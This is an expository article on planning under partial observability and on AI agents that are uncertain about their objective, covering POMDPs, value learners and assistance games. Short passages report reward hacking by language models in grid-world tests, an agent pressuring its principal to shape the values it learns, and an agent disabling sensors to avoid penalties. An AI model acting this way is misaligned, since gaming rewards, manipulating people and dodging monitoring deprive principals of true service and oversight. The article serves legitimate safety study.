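# Planning under partial observability when an AI agent's objective is uncertain

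## Background: planning when part of the situation is hidden

Planning under partial observability means choosing actions without seeing everything that affects their outcomes. A delivery robot may not know which floor it is on, and a doctor treats a disease observed only through its symptoms. In most of the literature the hidden part is a fact about the world, but it can also be the goal the agent should pursue. Designers can build an AI agent that starts with a probability distribution over the goals that its principal, the person it is meant to serve, might have. The agent updates this distribution as evidence comes in and takes the remaining uncertainty into account when it plans. AI safety researchers study this design because uncertainty about the goal can give an agent reason to ask questions, avoid drastic steps and let people switch it off.

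The mathematics predates the safety concern. The control theorist Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and operations researchers developed it over the following decades. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra explained it to an AI audience in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998), using the example of a robot that gets lost in an office building.

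### Markov decision processes

The simplest version of the problem hides nothing about the present. A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of:

- a set of states, each describing the whole situation at one moment;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s, a), a number that scores taking action a in state s;
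- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. This expected discounted sum equals the undiscounted total the agent would expect if the process had a chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step.

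A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. A fixed list of steps would break down the first time an action misfired, whereas a policy covers whatever happens. The best achievable value V(s) from each state satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. For a problem of modest size, a computer can find these values by starting with V = 0 everywhere and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge. An optimal policy then takes the maximising action in each state.

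An MDP allows any amount of uncertainty about what an action will do, but the agent must always know its current state.

### Hidden states and the belief update

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, removes that restriction. It keeps all the parts of an MDP and adds a set of observations and an observation function O(o | s′, a), the probability that the agent observes o after action a has led to state s′. The agent never sees the state itself. It keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability b(s) to each state, and it starts from a prior, the belief it holds before any evidence arrives. After taking action a and observing o, it computes a new belief:

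b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

This update applies Bayes' rule once per step. The sum uses the old belief and the action to compute the probability of each new state before the agent observes anything. The factor O then weights each state by how probable the observation would be in that state. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent divides the results by their total to make them add up to 1.

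Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray give a small example in the chapter *Beliefs* of their textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022). A caregiver can hear whether a baby is crying but cannot directly tell whether it is hungry. The baby cries 80% of the time when it is hungry and 10% of the time when it is not. If the caregiver ignores the baby, a hungry baby stays hungry, and one that isn't hungry has a 10% chance of becoming hungry. The caregiver initially believes there is a 50% chance that the baby is hungry, ignores it, and then hears it cry.

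| State | Old belief | After the action | Probability of crying | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sated | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| Hungry | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.440 | 0.907 |

A small part of the change, from 0.5 to 0.55, comes from the passage of time, and the rest comes from the cry. If the caregiver now feeds the baby, the belief that it is sated goes to 1 whatever the caregiver hears next, because feeding always works in this model.

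The result of that last step depends heavily on the model. If feeding sometimes failed and T left this out, the caregiver would be certain but wrong. The result also depends on the prior, and the same chapter warns that a strong initial belief concentrated far from the true state can lead to poor estimates even after many observations.

When the hidden fact never changes, the transition term drops out and the update simplifies to b′(s) ∝ O(o | s, a) b(s). The standard example is the tiger problem from Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. It can open a door or listen, and listening indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Starting from even odds, one growl on the left raises the probability of a tiger on the left to 0.85. A second raises it to 0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97. A growl on the right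 would then bring it back to 0.85.

### Why a belief can replace the history

Everything the agent knows is in its history, the full record of its actions and observations. This record grows at every step, so a planner needs to summarize it, but the obvious summaries discard too much information.

An agent that considers only its latest observation can miss evidence about its situation. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four squares, where the third from the left is marked as the goal and the other three look identical. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three plain squares. It tries to move east twice, each attempt succeeding with probability 0.9 and otherwise sending it west, and both times it sees a plain square. Not seeing the goal is evidence about where the agent is, so the probability that it is at the far right rises from a third to 0.450 after the first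 move and 0.736 after the second, even though the two observations are the same.

The most probable state is no better as a summary. An agent that acted only on its best guess would behave the same way at 51% confidence as at 99%, and would have no reason to stop and ask for directions.

Even a list of separate probabilities can leave out information an agent needs to choose an action. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two cells that may each contain an object. In one belief, exactly one cell is full, and it is equally likely to be either. In another, the cells are equally likely to be both full or both empty. Both beliefs give each cell a probability of one half of being full, but an action that earns a reward only when both cells are full has no chance of earning it under the first belief and an even chance under the second.

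The full belief keeps everything in the history that matters for the decision. By the Markov property, the past affects the future only through the present state, so the history is useful only as information about which state that is. The belief already contains this information because it is the probability of each state given the entire history. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. The agent can also compute the next belief from just the current one, the latest action and the latest observation. In the tiger problem, the growl sequences "left, left" and "left, right, left, left" both lead to a 0.97 probability that the tiger is on the left, so the agent has no reason to act differently after one than after the other.

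This turns a POMDP back into an ordinary MDP, one whose states are beliefs. The agent always knows its own belief, so nothing in the new problem is hidden. The actions stay as they were. The reward for an action is its average over the states the agent might be in, and the transitions follow from how probable each observation is and where the update would take the belief:

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

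Here b′ is the belief that the update produces after action a and observation o. Kaelbling and colleagues note that averaging the reward over the belief seems to reward the agent merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the agent cannot choose its beliefs, because the update determines them. If T and O are correct, the belief gives the true probabilities, so the averaged reward is the reward the agent should expect. This defence fails if the model is wrong.

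A drawback of the conversion is that even two hidden states allow infinitely many beliefs, one for every probability between 0 and 1, and exact planning over them is intractable in general.

A policy in a POMDP maps beliefs to actions. In the tiger problem, the agent's reward is 10 for opening the door with the prize, −100 for opening the door with the tiger, and −1 for listening. Suppose the agent has one decision left and gives probability p to the tiger being on the left. Opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p), which equals the −1 for listening at p = 0.9 and exceeds it above that. The best policy is therefore to open the right-hand door when p is above 0.9, open the left-hand door when p is below 0.1, and listen in between. Kaelbling and colleagues also computed a solution for the problem with no fixed end, in which the agent listens until it has heard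 two more growls from one side than from the other. When they cut the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the required difference rose from two growls to five.

The formalism treats listening like any other action. Every action may change the world, bring reward and yield information, and the Bellman equation combines these effects into a single value, which includes what decision theorists call the value of information. Sometimes the information is not worth the lost reward. In the baby problem, the caregiver can also sing, which reduces the reward by an extra 0.5 and makes crying a more reliable sign of hunger. According to *Crying Baby*, a companion page to the textbook, the best long-run policy is never to sing, whatever the belief.

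### The reward function as a given

The agent in the tiger problem does not know where the tiger is, but it knows the exact penalty for encountering it. The standard assumption is that a POMDP agent knows its reward function, though it may not know what reward it is getting, since that depends on a state it cannot see. Kaelbling and colleagues define planning as finding the best behaviour given "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics and a reward structure". Nearly three decades later, Solinas and colleagues still list the reward function among the fixed parts of the problem.

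Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, identifies a gap in how AI researchers have treated uncertainty. In the 1980s they accepted that a system would be uncertain about the current state and the effects of its actions, but they kept assuming that it knew the objective perfectly. Russell grants that this assumption may suit puzzles and games, where the rules define winning, but argues that it does not suit a system that recommends medical treatment, because the preferences of the patient, the family, the doctors and the insurer are not known at the outset.

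Even in small test environments, a reward that designers write down can easily fail to capture what they want. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran language models through text versions of simple grid worlds, each with a reward that the agent receives and a hidden score for what the designer actually wanted. In one of them, Boat Race, the designer wants laps of a circuit but rewards the agent for stepping onto arrow tiles along the way. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off one arrow tile and averaged 12.66 on the hidden score. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an open-weight model from Alibaba, completed laps and averaged 48.42.

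This is weaker evidence of a model exploiting its reward than it looks, because the laps also earned more of the written reward (24.07 against 9.43) and the prompts did not state the aim. Tomato Watering provides clearer evidence. GPT-5-mini collected 13.26 in written reward there but only 3.41 on the hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao consider this gap consistent with exploiting the observations from which the environment computes the reward.

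A designer can patch a reward loophole in a toy world, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that patching will not be enough in complex environments. In their model, an agent optimises a proxy, a reward that only approximates the true one. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective defined over outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large number of bits of information about the true reward. The result holds whether the designer writes the proxy by hand or fits it to data on human choices. They also note that most recorded cases of reward hacking have been benign.

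The difficulty remains even when designers are certain of their own preferences. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use the term "specification uncertainty" for the position of someone who could, given enough time, write a reward function that captures what they want, but who has not done so and does not know which function it would be. They treat the true reward as random, with a prior over the candidates. This prior expresses the designer's uncertainty, though they note that researchers more commonly interpret such a prior as the agent's own.

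On that second reading, the agent has beliefs about the reward function as well as the hidden state. Russell observes that an agent that could never get more evidence could average the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities, and treat the average as a known objective, which reduces the problem to the standard one. This averaging fails once the agent can receive evidence about the true objective while it works, as it does in assistance games, where agent and principal share a reward function that only the principal knows at the start.

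## Models that treat the objective as a hidden variable

A POMDP can hide any part of the state, so it can represent an agent's uncertainty about its objective without any new mathematics. The designer lists the candidate objectives, labels each with a value of θ, and adds θ to the state, which becomes a pair (s, θ). The agent sees s, which describes the world, but not θ, which determines the reward function R(s, a; θ). A household robot might see every dish in the kitchen without knowing whether its owner wants them washed by hand or in the machine.

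In the simplest version θ never changes, so the transition function for pairs is

T((s′, θ′) | (s, θ), a) = T(s′ | s, a) if θ′ = θ, and 0 otherwise.

Because the agent sees s, its belief only has to cover θ. If o is the evidence that arrives after action a, the update is b′(θ) ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) b(θ), and the Bellman equation becomes

V(s, b) = maxₐ [ Σ_θ b(θ) R(s, a; θ) + γ Σ_{s′,o} P(s′, o | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) ]

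If θ is fixed, the agent's actions can change what it knows about the goal but not the goal itself. Designers could let θ change over time, since people's preferences do. But an agent with some influence over how θ changes could then get more reward by steering it towards an objective that is easy to satisfy.

The evidence o in these equations can come from the world, a reward signal, or the principal's behaviour.

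### Evidence from the world

A stochastic shortest path problem is an MDP in which each action has a cost and the agent tries to reach a goal state at the lowest expected total cost. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with Goal Uncertainty* (Saisubramanian, Wray and colleagues, 2018) defines a version in which the agent does not know which states are goals. Its example is a robot that searches a building for people to rescue. The robot has a map, but only a probability distribution over where the victims are.

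They define the problem as a tuple ⟨X, S, A, T, C, s₀, S_G, P_G, Ω, O⟩:

- S, A, T and s₀ are the ordinary states, actions, transition function and starting state;
- C(s, a) is the cost of an action;
- S_G is the set of true goal states, which the agent does not know;
- P_G is the set of potential goals, which contains S_G;
- X = S × G is the set of pairs (s, g), where each g in G is a non-empty subset of P_G;
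- Ω and O are the observations and their probabilities.

The goal configuration g corresponds to θ. Four candidate rooms give 15 configurations, because more than one room may contain victims. The process ends when the agent is certain it has reached a goal.

The agent learns whether a potential goal state is a true goal when it reaches that state. A few "landmark" states give it accurate information about potential goals nearby, and in all other states it learns nothing about them. Saisubramanian and colleagues prove that the agent can therefore reach only finitely many beliefs, which reduces the problem to an ordinary shortest path problem with beliefs as its states. If other states gave noisy hints about the goals, the number of reachable beliefs could be infinite.

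This is goal uncertainty in a limited sense. The robot knows what counts as success and lacks only the victims' location. Like the tiger's position in the earlier example, that is a physical fact, and the robot can learn it by looking. If the robot did not know whether its owner cared more about the people or the documents in the building, it could search every room and still not find out.

### Rewards that the agent cannot always see

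In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It does not know the reward function at the start, so this function can also serve as θ. Researchers usually assume that the agent sees the reward after every action at no cost. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption because evaluating an outcome can be expensive. In a clinical trial, for example, the rewards are patient outcomes, and measuring them requires medical tests.

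In one model, the agent chooses an action at each step and decides whether to query the resulting reward, which it can see only by incurring a query cost c > 0. It tries to maximise its total reward, including the rewards it never sees, minus its total query costs. It should query when the expected value of the information is greater than c.

Suppose one slot machine always pays 5, and a new machine is equally likely to be one that always pays 8 or one that always pays 0. The new machine's expected payout is 4, so an agent with one round left should use the familiar machine. If the agent has n rounds left and seeing a payout costs c = 2, trying the new machine once and paying to see the result has an expected value of 4 − 2 + 6.5(n − 1). The 6.5 is the average of 8 and 5, because the agent will use whichever machine is better in the remaining rounds. This exceeds the 5n from the familiar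 machine when n is greater than 3. If the agent did not pay to see the result, it would learn nothing from the new machine and have no reason to try it.

Information is worth less when there is less time left to use it. Krueger and colleagues conclude that in a multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among options with unknown average payouts, the best strategy is to query for some number of rounds and then stop permanently. Deciding when to stop is difficult because one noisy observation rarely changes which option looks best, so an agent that considers only its next query will value that query at almost nothing and stop too early.

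In an MDP the agent also has to consider which rewards could affect its decisions. Every game of chess passes through the opening position, so there is no point in querying the reward there. Krueger and colleagues built a test environment around this idea, in which a long path splits at the end and only the rewards of the last two states are worth querying. The agent can also learn the transitions without making queries, and sometimes it should do this first so that it can choose its queries better. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) relates the problem to Bayes-adaptive MDPs, in which the agent plans with a belief about the unknown parts of its model. In the paper's version, the agent knows the transitions and is uncertain only about the rewards.

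Active reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can always observe its reward if it accepts a penalty. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) considers cases where the reward may be unavailable. In its example, a household robot gets rewards from the homeowner and from sensors around the house, but the owner may be out and a sensor may be broken. A monitored MDP therefore combines two processes, the environment and a monitor that determines what the agent sees of its reward. It is written as the tuple ⟨Sᵉ, Aᵉ, Pᵉ, Rᵉ, M, Sᵐ, Aᵐ, Pᵐ, Rᵐ, γ⟩, where the superscript e marks the states, actions, transitions and rewards of the environment, and m marks those of the monitor. The monitor's state might record whether a sensor is on, and a monitor action might switch it on.

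At each step, the environment produces a reward rᵉ that the agent does not see directly. The agent instead sees a proxy reward r̂, which the monitor function M produces from rᵉ and the monitor's state and action. Sometimes r̂ is ⊥, meaning that the reward is unobservable. The agent still tries to maximise the discounted sum of rᵉ + rᵐ, where rᵐ can represent a penalty for monitoring.

The monitor does not affect rᵉ, so spilling water on the floor is just as bad when the owner is out. Parisi and colleagues warn that an agent could mistakenly treat missing feedback as a sign that all behaviour is equally good, or treat disabling a sensor as a way to avoid a penalty.

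Common exploration methods, such as optimism, can also fail when rewards are missing. Optimism assumes that an untried option is as good as possible. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a world with a small coin, a large coin that is farther away, and a button that the agent must press before it can see what a coin is worth. An optimistic agent values both coins equally and takes the nearer one. Because it never sees the reward, it never corrects its estimate. To learn the best policy, it must first press the button, which brings no reward.

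The 2024 paper does not give the agent a prior over reward functions. If a designer adds one, the model becomes a POMDP with state (sᵉ, sᵐ, θ), in which r̂ is evidence about θ. Research on monitored MDPs began with small problems in which the agent could keep a table of every state. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) uses function approximation so that an agent can generalise from monitored states to unmonitored ones. The agent must still be able to see some rewards. A 2025 version of the paper calls a problem "hopeless" if, for example, the agent can never observe a reward.

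### Dewey's value learner

An agent that never sees a reward can still learn its objective if something else counts as evidence. Daniel Dewey proposed a general design of this kind, the value learner, in *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey was concerned that a highly capable reinforcement learner would pursue rewards rather than what people want. A value learner instead has a set of candidate utility functions U, each of which scores a complete interaction history h, meaning everything the agent does and observes. It chooses the action a that maximises

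Σ_h P(h | past, a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h)

The first probability predicts how the history will continue. The second weights each utility function given that whole history, including the part that has not happened yet.

Suppose an agent thinks its principal is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the agent scored every future with its present weights on the two utility functions, either drink would be worth 0.5, and asking first would not help. If the weights are conditional on the history, asking and then bringing the chosen drink is worth 1, because the answer will put all the weight on the right utility function. *Value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong post, explains the same feature with the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich.

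Dewey's formula leaves the designer to specify P(U | h), the rule for what counts as evidence. In a POMDP, P(U | h) follows from a prior and a likelihood by Bayes' rule. The agent's expected future belief then equals its present belief, so it cannot expect to push the belief in a chosen direction. A carelessly written rule may lack this property. If the rule treated the word "coffee" as proof that the principal wants coffee, however the agent obtained it, an agent that found coffee easier to make would have a reason to pressure the principal into saying the word. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) addresses this problem of agents with a motive to influence which values they learn.

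### Evidence from the principal's behaviour

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) builds on the observation that people often reveal their goals by starting to pursue them. In its hidden-goal MDP, the principal has a goal, such as cooking a particular dish or finding a particular folder on a computer. The agent sees the state of the world and all the principal's actions, but not the goal, and the two take turns acting.

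The tuple is ⟨S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G⟩:

- S is the set of world states and G the finite set of possible goals;
- A contains the principal's actions and A′ the agent's, which usually include doing nothing;
- T(s, g, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′ when the goal is g;
- R(s, g, a) is the reward, judged from the principal's point of view;
- π(a | s, g) is the principal's policy, which gives the probability of each of the principal's actions in state s under goal g;
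- I_S and I_G are the distributions of the initial state and the goal.

Transitions can depend on the goal, which makes communication easier to model, but often they do not, and then all evidence about the goal comes from the principal's policy π. When the principal takes action a in state s, the agent updates its belief to b′(g) ∝ π(a | s, g) b(g). The principal does not have to act optimally, but the agent must know or estimate π.

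Fern and colleagues also describe the model as a collection of MDPs, one for each goal. The agent stays in one of these MDPs for the whole episode but doesn't know which. If it knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP whose transitions combine the effects of its own action and the principal's reply. Because the goal is hidden, the problem is a POMDP over S × G. In the worst case, it is as hard to solve as a general POMDP, even though the only hidden variable is fixed.

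A hidden-goal MDP treats the principal as part of the environment. Its tuple includes the principal's policy π alongside the transition function, and π does not change in response to what the agent has understood. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the principal a second decision-maker. Its model, often shortened to CIRL, is named after inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming the behaviour is optimal or close to it.

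"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" identifies two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning alone. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee in the morning could learn to want coffee itself, when its objective should be to satisfy the person's preferences, whatever these turn out to be. Second, efficient behaviour is a poor way to teach. Someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee would do better to explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are than to make a cup as quickly as possible.

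A CIRL game is a tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, where H (human) marks the principal and R (robot) marks the agent:

- S is the set of world states;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the two players' action sets;
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) gives the transition probabilities;
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters θ;
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward function that both players share;
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the joint distribution of the initial state and θ;
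- γ is the discount factor.

Both players know P₀, but only the principal learns the actual θ. At each step, both see the state, act simultaneously, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward. The agent's policy can depend only on past states and actions, so the agent receives the reward without seeing it. The tuple doesn't include a policy for the principal, because finding a good one is part of the problem.

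Researchers now usually call these models assistance games. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis by Hadfield-Menell (2021), describes CIRL as the base case, with one principal and one agent. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to hidden-goal MDPs as well. Its agent helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft, and θ is the entire plan of the house, a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either player earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 goals.

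### Fixed and strategic principals

If the principal follows a fixed policy πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), the agent can solve an assistance game as a single-agent problem. Laidlaw and colleagues credit this result to Shah and colleagues (2020) and call the resulting problem an assistance POMDP. The construction averages over what the principal might do:

T′(s′ | s, θ, aᴿ) = Σ_{aᴴ} πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ)

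R′(s, θ, aᴿ) = Σ_{aᴴ} πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

The hidden part of the state is θ, and the agent observes the next state and the principal's action. Once both actions are known, the next state gives no further information about θ, so the belief update is b′(θ) ∝ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) b(θ). An optimal policy for this POMDP is the agent's best response to πᴴ, meaning it maximizes expected reward when the principal follows πᴴ. If the principal also reacted to earlier events, the state would have to record them.

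Modeling the principal as following a fixed policy leaves out the possibility that the principal will adapt to the agent. In a small example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The principal first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The agent then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

A principal who ignores the agent will make two of whichever item is worth more. An agent that expects this and starts from a uniform prior will see two paperclips, conclude that θ is above 0.5, and make 90 paperclips. That is a mistake when θ is 0.52, because 90 paperclips are worth 46.8, while 50 of each item are worth 50. A principal who takes the agent into account will make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). The agent will infer that the two items are worth about the same and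 make 50 of each. Making one of each reduces the value of the principal's own output by at most 0.11 and raises the value of the agent's output by up to 5.

The average gain here is small, from 69.0 to 69.3 in total, because θ is rarely so close to the middle. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, acting as an expert would when alone is not always part of an optimal policy pair, the two policies that together earn the most. They conclude that designers should expect users to depart from efficient behaviour to communicate.

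The agent's interpretation of an action therefore depends on what the principal would have done under every other θ. Making one of each item is informative only because a principal with a strong preference would have made two of a kind. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence of the agent's belief on the principal's entire policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. When the principal chooses that policy with the agent's interpretation in mind, the two players' problems must be solved together.

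To find an optimal policy pair, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees what both players see but does not know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the agent an action and gives the principal a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The coordinator's problem is again a POMDP. Because θ is the principal's only private information, the hidden states are just the pairs (s, θ), so the agent needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of candidate goals. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) find a way to avoid the computation this adds.

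The assistance POMDP gives the agent's best policy for a principal whose behaviour it can already predict, while the coordinator's POMDP gives the most that the pair could achieve if they agreed on their policies before the principal learned θ. Real users have made no such agreement, and a code that only one side knows can do great harm. In the office supplies example, the players could agree that two staples mean "make paperclips". When θ is 1 this earns 90, nearly as much as the best possible total of 92. But if only the agent uses the code, a principal who makes two paperclips will get 90 worthless staples, for a total of 2. Hadfield-Menell finds the same weakness in a related game, where strategies that use actions purely as messages can achieve optimal learning but perform arbitrarily badly if the agent decodes them wrongly.

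Laidlaw and colleagues use a fixed model of the principal, which avoids the need for an agreement but makes the agent depend on the model being accurate. In *A decision theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, Gori et al. favour models with two decision-makers for interface design and work out when these reduce to simpler models.

### When more than the goal is hidden

In a standard assistance game, both players see the whole world and the principal knows θ from the start. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that both players see the whole world. A partially observable assistance game adds two parts to the CIRL tuple, which becomes ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, {Ωᴴ, Ωᴿ}, O, P₀, γ⟩. Ωᴴ and Ωᴿ are the sets of observations that the principal and the agent can receive, and O(oᴴ, oᴿ | s′, aᴴ, aᴿ)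 gives their joint probabilities. The principal still knows θ, but each player may know something about the world that the other does not. The agent's belief about θ is then no longer a sufficient summary, because each player may also have to reason about what the other has seen.

*The assistive multi-armed bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the second assumption. The principal does not know the average rewards of a bandit's arms and learns them from experience. The agent sees which arms the principal chooses but not the resulting rewards, so it has to infer both what the principal has seen and the average reward of each arm. Chan and colleagues find that a principal who does better alone does not necessarily do better with help, because a strategy that does worse alone may reveal more of what the principal has observed.

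Other variants change when the agent gets information or what kind it gets. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), the agent acts for a while, then learns the whole reward function at once. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies repeated interactions in which the principal sees a state of the world that is hidden from the agent, and the agent sees only the principal's actions.

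The table compares the main models.

| Model | What is hidden from the agent | Who knows it | What counts as evidence | Can the goal change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-uncertain shortest path | Which states are goals | Possibly nobody | Observations at potential goals and landmarks | No |
| Active reinforcement learning | The reward function | Possibly nobody in advance; an evaluator can judge outcomes as they occur | Rewards the agent pays to see | No |
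| Monitored MDP | The reward function, and some of the rewards received | Possibly nobody in advance; a person or sensor may report rewards | Proxy rewards, when the monitor shows them | No |
| Value learner | The right utility function | Left open | Whatever the designer specifies | No, though one utility function can score early and late events differently |
| Hidden-goal MDP | The principal's goal | The principal | Actions from the principal's fixed policy | Only between episodes |
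| Assistance game (CIRL) | The reward parameter θ | The principal | Actions the principal may choose in order to teach | No |
| Partially observable assistance game | θ and parts of the world state | The principal knows θ; each player may see different parts of the world | The agent's own observations, which may include the principal's actions | No |
| Assistive bandit | The arms' average payouts and what the principal has seen | Nobody at first; the principal learns the payouts | Which arms the principal chooses | No |

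## How behaviour changes the agent's belief about the goal

An agent that learns a goal from behaviour needs a likelihood model, which gives the probability of each action under each candidate goal. In hidden-goal MDPs and assistance POMDPs, this model is the principal's policy πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), and the designer chooses its form. That choice matters because the same action can be strong evidence about the goal under one model and no evidence under another.

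The agent updates its belief with Bayes' rule after each of the principal's actions. If the principal's policy depends only on the current state and the goal, the likelihood of a whole sequence is the product of the likelihoods of its actions, so updating after each action gives the same belief as updating once on the whole sequence.

### The Boltzmann-rational model

The simplest likelihood model assumes that the principal always takes the best action. It breaks down at the first mistake, when the probability of the true goal falls to zero and no later evidence can raise it again. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, use a more forgiving model that is well established in psychology and econometrics. A Boltzmann-rational principal chooses better actions more often but sometimes makes mistakes:

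π(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the value of taking action a in state s when the goal is θ, including later rewards. The rationality coefficient β controls how strongly the principal favours better actions. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the principal's choices concentrate on the best ones.

If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, the principal takes the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5. Suppose the first action is worth 1 more under goal A, and the second is worth 1 more under goal B. Seeing the principal take the first action multiplies the odds of A by exp(β), so an agent that started from even odds now gives A a probability of 0.73 at β = 1 or 0.993 at β = 5. At β = 1, seeing the principal take the first action again would raise that probability to only 0.88.

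An agent that assumes a high β draws strong conclusions from the actions it observes, including mistakes. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Whatever the value of β, an action that is equally likely under two goals leaves their relative odds unchanged, which is why some goals remain indistinguishable however long the agent watches.

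### Literal and pragmatic inference

Under literal inference, the agent assumes that the principal acts as if alone, so Q is the value of pursuing the goal, ignoring what the agent will learn. Under pragmatic inference, the agent assumes that the principal chooses actions partly to inform it, so Q also includes the value of the help the agent gives because an action changed its belief.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the difference with an agent that knows walking on the pavement is acceptable and watches a principal walk to learn whether walking on the grass is too. If it is, a principal who acts as if alone is equally likely to take either route, but one who is teaching will always cross the grass to show that it is allowed.

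Suppose the agent starts with even odds that the grass is off limits, then sees the principal keep to the pavement. A literal agent raises this probability to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two thirds. A pragmatic agent raises it to 1, because it assumes the principal is teaching and would have used the grass if that were allowed. This certainty is unfounded if the principal was not thinking about the agent.

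People change their behaviour when they teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments with 60 people each. In one, participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others earned it according to how well a partner did after seeing their route. For two of the goals, people who were showing the task approached from the side that best distinguished that goal from the others on an average of 1.82 of three trials, against 1.05 for people who were only doing it.

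The other experiment used tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, giving eight possible reward functions. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were demonstrating it made detours across several safe colours, stayed on safe coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and sometimes walked in loops where two safe colours met. Ho and colleagues found that even a standard literal learning algorithm benefited from these demonstrations.

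Pragmatic inference is harder to compute because the principal's best action and the agent's best interpretation depend on each other. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task to find a fixed point, where the principal's policy and the agent's interpretation are consistent with each other.

In a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes, a teaching principal and a pragmatic agent made the right dish 97% of the time at β = 5, compared with 46% for a principal who ignored the agent's inferences and an agent that interpreted actions literally. The success rates were 100% and 71% with a perfectly rational principal, and 29% and 24% with a very noisy one (β = 1). Each comparison changes both players at once, so it measures the combined benefit of teaching and pragmatic interpretation.

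In a smaller test with two recipes, the agent at first believes that the principal wants salad, but the principal wants soup. On the second turn, the principal waits. A pragmatic agent infers that the dish is soup, since someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. A literal agent sees the same actions and fails to infer the right dish.

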